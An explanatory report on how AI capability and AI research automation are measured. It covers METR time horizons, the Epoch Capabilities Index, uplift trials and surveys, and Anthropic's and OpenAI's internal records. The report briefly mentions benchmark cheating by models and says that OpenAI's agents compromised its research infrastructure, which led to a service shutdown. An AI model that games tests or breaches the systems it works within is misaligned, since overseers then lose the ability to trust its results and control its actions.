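METR endorsed none of these as a robust measurement. The answer to a forecasting question about a "100-hour time horizon" could therefore depend on how cheating is counted, so the question's resolution criteria would have to specify this.

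In November METR introduced harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The figures for how long the longest tasks take humans are estimates, and few people could be paid to spend months on a task just to time it.

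### Tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in early 2026 that the same AI systems had a far longer horizon on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and inexpensive to verify, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. He put the 50% horizon on these tasks at somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and thought the gap could plausibly be well over 100 times. He had expected a factor of about four. At 90% reliability, the horizon would be much shorter, more like hours or days.

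When a computer can score a programming task, an AI system can write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passes them. A bad decision halfway through shows up as a failed test, and the system can repair it. Companies can also train on these tasks more easily, because a computer can score millions of attempts. A system that always noticed and repaired its mistakes could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would have no limit. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the time horizon on these tasks to be easier than the last, so extending METR's trend at a constant rate would underestimate progress on them.

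Greenblatt tested AI agents on two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later nudging, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. They did less well on a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it, because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

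A single system can therefore have very different horizons on different work:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon compared with METR's main tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software that is cheap to verify and needs few new ideas | About 20 times longer | Redwood Research |
| Randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | Redwood Research |
| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Epoch AI |

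The tasks that matter most for transformative AI may be those that are hard to check, such as choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Greenblatt thought that AI systems' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

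### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons only work for tasks that someone can time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times, so it can draw on benchmarks of many kinds. Nguyen and Fithian note that it uses item-response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The model gives each AI system an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then predicts the system's score from

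log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

and a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The index links an old benchmark to a new one through systems that took both. Suppose system A scores 50% on an old test and system B scores 90%. On a newer, harder test, B scores 10% and system C scores 50%. If both tests have a steepness of 1, B is 2.2 units above A and C is 2.2 units above B, so C is 4.4 units above A even though they never took the same test. In this way, the index can compare a system from 2023 with one from 2026 even after every test from 2023 has saturated.

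However, the units have no meaning outside the index. A ten-point gap might separate a system that can run a project from one that can't, or it might make no difference at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six systems real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the index.

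### The bend at Mythos Preview

An index of this kind doesn't saturate easily, so it can show whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic used one this way when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It scored its models on public and internal benchmarks, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. It then drew two straight lines through the results, one before a chosen model and one after. If AI research had begun to accelerate, the second line should be steeper.

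| Where the slope changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| At Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows because it is estimated from years of models. The slope after the break is estimated from very few, and with the later break it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6. A rate of 67.4 points a year is a gain of about 11 points in two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the same gain would have been about 34 points a year, roughly twice the old rate instead of four times. A company's choice of announcement date can therefore double or halve the apparent acceleration.

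Anyone who picks the break after looking at the chart will also be tempted to put it where the bend looks sharpest. It would be safer to set the rule for choosing the break in advance, report the result for every reasonable break, and wait for several more models. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the old trend, so the jump might have been a one-off gain from a bigger or better-trained model. Anthropic didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

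A larger training run could produce the same bend in the trend as the automation of AI research, so even a real bend doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but declined to publish the details.

More models have since become available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's progress with access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The twofold estimate is close to Anthropic's estimate from the earlier break and far below 4.28. Because the whole interval is above 1, the finding is better evidence of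 acceleration than a single surprising model was.

### GDPval and other broad measures

OpenAI organised GDPval by occupation instead of ability, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced practitioners wrote the tasks from their own work, and each asks for a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so a system exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

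Epoch AI argues that such scores predict automation poorly because benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. As an alternative, one of its writers gave AI agents three pieces of real work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- Rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original.
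- Write a newsletter article from data supplied by the writer. After about forty comments over two rounds, it still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again.
- Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. One agent got the main text onto the first site but made up the footnotes.

The writer gave AI a 5% chance of doing the article well enough by the end of 2026, and about a 10% chance for each of the other tasks. The writer found the article easier than the website, but AI seemed further from being able to do it, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it.

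This is a small test in one unusual workplace, and a more skilled user might have got better results. But even a bigger test would be limited because work changes as AI improves. If AI learned to prepare good podcast questions, Epoch's staff would spend their time on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A system can therefore pass a test of today's tasks while people still do most of the job.

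The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a broader but less precise measure in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from level 1 to level 5 (roughly human ability) in nine domains: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Experts put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every domain. The scales include physical and social abilities that most benchmarks don't test, so an AI that is good at programming is less likely to be mistaken for one that can do most kinds of work. But five levels are too coarse to show monthly changes, and the 2024 ratings are now badly out of date.

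### Tests as an early signal

A high score is misleading if the answers were in the system's training data, a problem known as contamination. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open models only through providers that don't store the data. Greenblatt's examples included tasks with no solution on the internet, so those successes can't have come from memorized solutions. An index that combines many benchmarks is more vulnerable to contamination, because some of the benchmarks have public questions.

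Gaps in the published record can also mislead. METR has limited staff and says that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also publishes a figure only once a model is public, so a company could have a much better system in-house that the chart doesn't show. These delays make the frontier look lower than it is, while a company that publishes only its best results makes it look higher. Companies also set conditions on outside access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR didn't change its conclusions as a result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its research that METR found most informative.

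A more serious objection is that the test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best public models on 1 September, the projection was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

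That gap is much larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, but Naam's horizons are converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, which adds another source of error. The result also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If a quarter of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information or an impossible request, no task is short enough for 80% success, and the 80% horizon falls to zero even for a very capable system. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks, and his comparison is still good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can delegate without supervision.

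Tests remain useful because they give results early. METR usually needs one to two weeks for an evaluation, while a productivity trial takes months and national statistics take longer. Tests can also help estimate roughly how long an ability will take to spread to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, at very different levels. Epoch AI says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the main ones but also double about twice a year. That gap is five to seven doublings, so screen work would be about three years behind software. The calculation fails for abilities that improve at a different rate, and Greenblatt's evidence suggests that judgement is one of them. The gap between an AI system's programming and its judgement could therefore keep growing while both improve.

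## Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a worker or team produces in a given time. If a researcher with AI does in one day what would otherwise take two, the uplift is 2. Capability tests don't measure uplift directly, because they leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the results. Estimates for programmers and AI researchers range from below 1, meaning AI slows them down, to about 4. Newer models account for part of that range, but much comes from differences in method.

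### METR's randomised trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public, and had contributed to them for five years on average. Each listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long every job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to do without. The trial measured

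S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, S was +19%. Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, an uplift of 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

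Developers had to define each task before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or packages of changes, and found gains of 14 to 51%. AI can raise these counts without raising productivity, because it may write longer code for the same function, or people may split the same work into smaller packages. Some laboratory experiments had also found large speed-ups, but on artificial exercises such as building a very basic web server, a task that probably appears many times in AI training data.

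The slowdown doesn't generalise far, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues also warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same work. The developers' misjudgement of AI's effect on their speed matters for longer, since every survey of uplift relies on people to judge that effect correctly.

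METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

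Both later results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. METR also considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

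Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total time by 20%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. The recorded times had also become doubtful, because some people worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent.

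METR has considered several new designs. It could run shorter, more intense trials at higher pay, which would reduce refusals. It could hand out fixed tasks, but these would be less like real work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might drive away even more of the keenest users. As AI improves, it costs more to pay people to work without it, so this kind of evidence becomes scarcer as it becomes more important. A randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code began with a survey of 1,260 researchers in early 2026, but had no results at that stage. METR's trial results are for tools that are now about a year old or older.

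### What workers report

Surveys are cheap to run, and a company can use them to assess a model it hasn't released, but "productivity" can mean several things. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work they produced with it). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, which was measured with three differently worded questions.

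The speed-up in researchers' work can differ from the increase in its value because people take on different work once AI makes it faster. For example, a researcher might spend a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and get no help from AI with anything else. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the speed-up is 3.9. But the researcher would never have built the website by hand, and the project hardly benefits from it. Value is closer to what an indicator of AI progress should measure, though it is harder to estimate. Two of METR's questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed.

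Some of the very high answers look wrong. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The sample also isn't representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

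Respondents also estimated their value uplift a year earlier, and the median was 1.3. At that time, the developers in Becker and colleagues' study were slower with AI but believed they were faster by about that much. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its estimate could still be right, but both groups may have made the same mistake in judging their own gains.

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) describes a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, who reported a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. They also thought 27% of their work would not have been done without Claude, so part of the gain probably came from work that nobody had considered worth doing before. In the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents estimated how much more they got done "in the same time"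 and recalled the effect twelve months earlier.

The highest figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question was about the kind of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on because AI made it easy, such as small websites. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including this extra work. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

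METR has examined another Anthropic survey in detail, a smaller one about the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Its main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic relied on the answers when it argued that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults:

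- Only 16 people responded.
- The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.
- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
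- Five people first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the eleven whose answers were reassuring.

One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR criticised this for counting a missing response as a negative one. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, largely because of outside evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

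Anthropic then asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. It reports that one thought the model already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, though it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did. These answers are hard to reconcile with the poll of 130 unless a model can quadruple people's output without being able to do a junior colleague's job. That is possible, but it would be surprising if the fourfold gain applied to everything a researcher does.

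### Working back from lines of code

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from how much people produce. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the same article elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

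Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July 2026 what the figure would imply for uplift if the new code were as good as the old. His calculation uses five quantities:

- M is the factor by which code output per person has grown, here 8.
- g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding.
- β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half.
- σ is how readily more coding makes up for less of the other work, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing.
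- U is the researcher's uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as making the researcher three times faster at everything.

Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other work, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. The result then follows in three steps:

1. In the standard economic model of how two kinds of work combine, U^(σ−1) = βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β).
2. The best share of time to spend on coding changes from β to βg^(σ−1) ÷ U^(σ−1).
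3. Code output is coding time multiplied by coding speed, so it grows by the ratio of the new share to the old one, times g. This gives M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1).

If σ is 2, step 1 gives U = (g + 1)/2 and step 3 gives g² = 8U. Together they give g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.83 and U is about 2.91. If σ is 0.5, the two steps lead to the same equation with √g in place of g, so g is about 23.3, and step 3 gives U = 64/g, or about 2.75. If σ is 1, step 3 reduces to M = g. The formula in step 1 approaches U = g^β as σ approaches 1, so U is √8, or about 2.83.

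| σ | Speed-up of coding (g) | Share of time on coding after AI | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because researchers could produce eight times as much code in two ways. AI may make coding far faster, in which case other work soon becomes the bottleneck and takes up most of their day. Or AI may speed up coding less, but researchers spend most of the day coding because more code is so useful. Kwa points out that the close agreement is partly luck, since σ has almost no effect when M is close to e² (about 7.39) but matters more at other values.

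The calculation also gives some evidence about σ. If σ were 0 and half of people's time originally went to other work, code output could at most double, because any more code would be useless. That would rule out an eightfold rise. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take up less than 17% of people's time. Anthropic could check this by recording how its staff spend their time.

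Kwa's choice of β matters much more. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. With σ at 1, uplift is 8^β, so it is 2 if coding took up a third of the time before AI and 4 if it took up two thirds.

The new code may also be less valuable than the old. Kwa first allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without access to AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting by the middle of that range, about 1.83, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because output per person jumped from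 2.5 to 5.8 times the baseline in one quarter, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones.

The assumption that people allocate their time well is probably the weakest one. Kwa concludes from the increase in code that code must be valuable, but the increase could equally mean that people are writing more of it than they should. He gives examples from METR of code nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa also admits that coding with AI is often more fun, and the developers in the first trial chose to use AI even though it slowed them down. If much of the additional code at Anthropic went into products, we could learn little from it about research.

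Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on the first trial, commented that if AI is 1.5 times wordier and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula with σ at 1 would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from any single measure. However, Kwa counts only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, his figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

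### From uplift to faster AI progress

Even an uplift of 4 would not make AI progress four times faster, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a company doesn't get more chips when its researchers work faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt converts uplift into an AI progress speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress as a whole. He estimates that the pace of research on better methods grows roughly as

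(labour speed-up)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If both quadruple, research goes four times as fast. If only labour does, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt also estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast.

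The exponent is a guess. Greenblatt finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and with those a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.3 or 2.1. He also means the formula for increases of up to about thirtyfold. With his preferred value of 0.55, the main estimates convert as follows:

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Implied AI progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own estimate for Mythos Preview at Anthropic | 1.55 | 1.18 |
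| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| Median in Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 4 | 1.75 |

Greenblatt has little confidence in the figure of 1.55, though he thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than 4. In February 2026, before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, which is similar to the first row. Kwa also converts his uplift of 2.83 to 1.77, using only the first part of Greenblatt's method. The 1.77 is for the speed of research, and the speed-up of all AI progress would be about 1.5.

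Anthropic accepted that an uplift of around 4 was consistent with its experience, but estimated that this sped up progress by less than a factor of 2, the level at which its safety policy treats acceleration as dramatic. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it had observed. By Greenblatt's method, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough. If the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift and doubling it takes an uplift of 40, then an uplift of 4 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Anthropic has not published its calculation, and Greenblatt thinks it should either do so or let outsiders review it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly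 faster but not yet twice as fast.

The faster improvement of Anthropic's recent models doesn't establish how much AI speeds up its researchers, because, as Anthropic notes, the pace of progress also depends on staff numbers, tools and computing power. To settle the question, Anthropic or an outside group would have to measure uplift better. If Greenblatt came to believe that the uplift from Mythos Preview was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI contributes as much to AI research as people do would drop from five years to two and a half. Most of that change would come from learning that the models are more capable than he had thought, not from the faster progress itself.

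Greenblatt would first want to know the exact wording of Anthropic's question and how long people spent answering it. He would then survey staff who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and would prefer an outside organisation to interview them. METR would ask managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work more soberly than those people do. It has also suggested asking workers how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them. To estimate how uplift translates into progress, METR's review recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and how much companies spend on different research inputs.

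Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra sees the mixed results so far as a reason to run more randomised trials, including ones that companies run when they introduce AI products internally. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already use, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's second trial. A month may be too short for research to show results, and the trial would measure only the gain over the previous model. But the company could multiply the gains from several releases together and compare the total with how much its staff believe AI has sped them up.

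## Company records of how much AI research is done by AI

AI research automation is the use of AI to do some of the work of developing AI. Many researchers consider it the most important leading indicator of transformative AI, because AI that improves AI could shorten every later step. For example, suppose the remaining steps would take ten years at today's pace. If AI doubled the pace after two years and doubled it again two years later, they would take five years.

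Researchers disagree about whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate progress, and others who think that faster researchers would soon run short of computing power. Anthropic responds to a different doubt, that AI lacks the judgement to choose good problems. It argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which it says AI agents already do well.

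A few companies hold most of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. CSET also found that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which concern human oversight of AI. These six bear most directly on how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving:

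| Metric | What the company records | Sign of more automation | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI's results on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas to test | Better results, especially if AI alone beats people working with AI | Answers in the training data |
| Compute efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Large, sustained reductions | Larger training runs |
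| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, from time-tracking software | Less time writing code, more time directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding or the job market |
| Use of compute | Computing power for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | A growing share for internal AI use | Changes in customer demand |
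| Capital's share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs or dearer chips |

Capital's share of spending is the easiest to calculate:

(computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

If a company spends $6 billion on computing, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else, computing's share of its spending is 60%. If computing costs rise to $12 billion and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 75% ($12 billion of $16 billion). The extra $6 billion might pay for agents that do researchers' work or for one huge training run, or the price of computing might have doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining this metric with a measure of how compute is used, which separates training from running agents. They also mention a broader version that would count human labour anywhere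 in the supply chain. That version would come close to measuring progress towards Cotra's self-sufficient AI.

Compute efficiency is closer to a direct measure of progress. If reaching a given test score took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training last year and takes 5 × 10²⁴ this year, the company needs 50% less computing power, a twofold improvement. If it takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ next year, that is a further 75% reduction, or a fourfold improvement. Progress would have gone from one doubling a year to two, but the percentage would have risen only from 50 to 75, so a multiple shows the acceleration more clearly.

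However, efficiency gains have several causes. Some new methods help large models more than small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company could therefore appear to have found better methods just by training larger models. Efficiency also doesn't show how good the best system is. Reaching 50% on a test could take less computing power every year while the top score stayed at 75%.

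A company's research headcount can rise even as AI does more of the research. As long as some of the work needs people, each person may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest, so the company might hire more researchers until shortly before it needs none.

Research evaluations give the earliest signal, and Anthropic has published several. Whenever it releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another project, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results.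 The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, then showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. The rise between models is more informative, provided that the judge does not favour suggestions like its own.

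### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it announced that it had met this goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

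The definition specifies a kind of task and a rough length, but no success rate, fixed set of tasks or outside judge. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal according to the company's own metrics. Those metrics also show that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A task of a few days is several times longer. OpenAI's claim can still be true because its definition allows human direction, but an observer who expected an intern to finish such tasks alone would conclude that OpenAI had not met the goal.

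### Running time and spending

OpenAI's records of how much its researchers use agents are much more precise. The company counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

OpenAI published an update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' running time had reached an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

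The value of this use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, grew even faster:

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The October figure for the 90th percentile comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

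The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson. Emberson fitted trend lines whose slope could change at a break point and estimated the recent rate from the latest segment. That rate can't last long, because twelve more monthly doublings would raise the median from $2,400 to nearly $10 million per researcher per day. Growth may already have slowed a little, since the median rose by 62% between September and October, a doubling time of about six weeks. Spending will have to level off eventually even if agents keep getting better, so a slowdown would be poor evidence that research automation had stalled.

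A rise in spending is also ambiguous. OpenAI lists possible causes including more activity, a switch to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their supporting software behave. If every researcher switched to a model that cost twice as much for the same task, spending would double even if the amount of research stayed the same. List prices also differ from OpenAI's cost of running its own models.

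The allocation of computing power can change suddenly for reasons unrelated to automation. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service its training depended on. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The Astra figures alone could therefore suggest a much larger fall in research than occurred.

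### Which parts of research the agents do

Total running time doesn't show what the agents are doing. To find out, OpenAI sorted their output with a classification of AI research that Epoch AI had developed. It is modelled on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work, and has six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
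3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware.
5. Analyse experiments, models and other people's work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI hopes that companies will use these categories in published reports and in surveys of how much AI helps with each task. If two companies report on "writing experiment code", readers can compare their reports more easily than if each company defines "coding" in its own way.

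In January 2026, most of the agents' output at OpenAI was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

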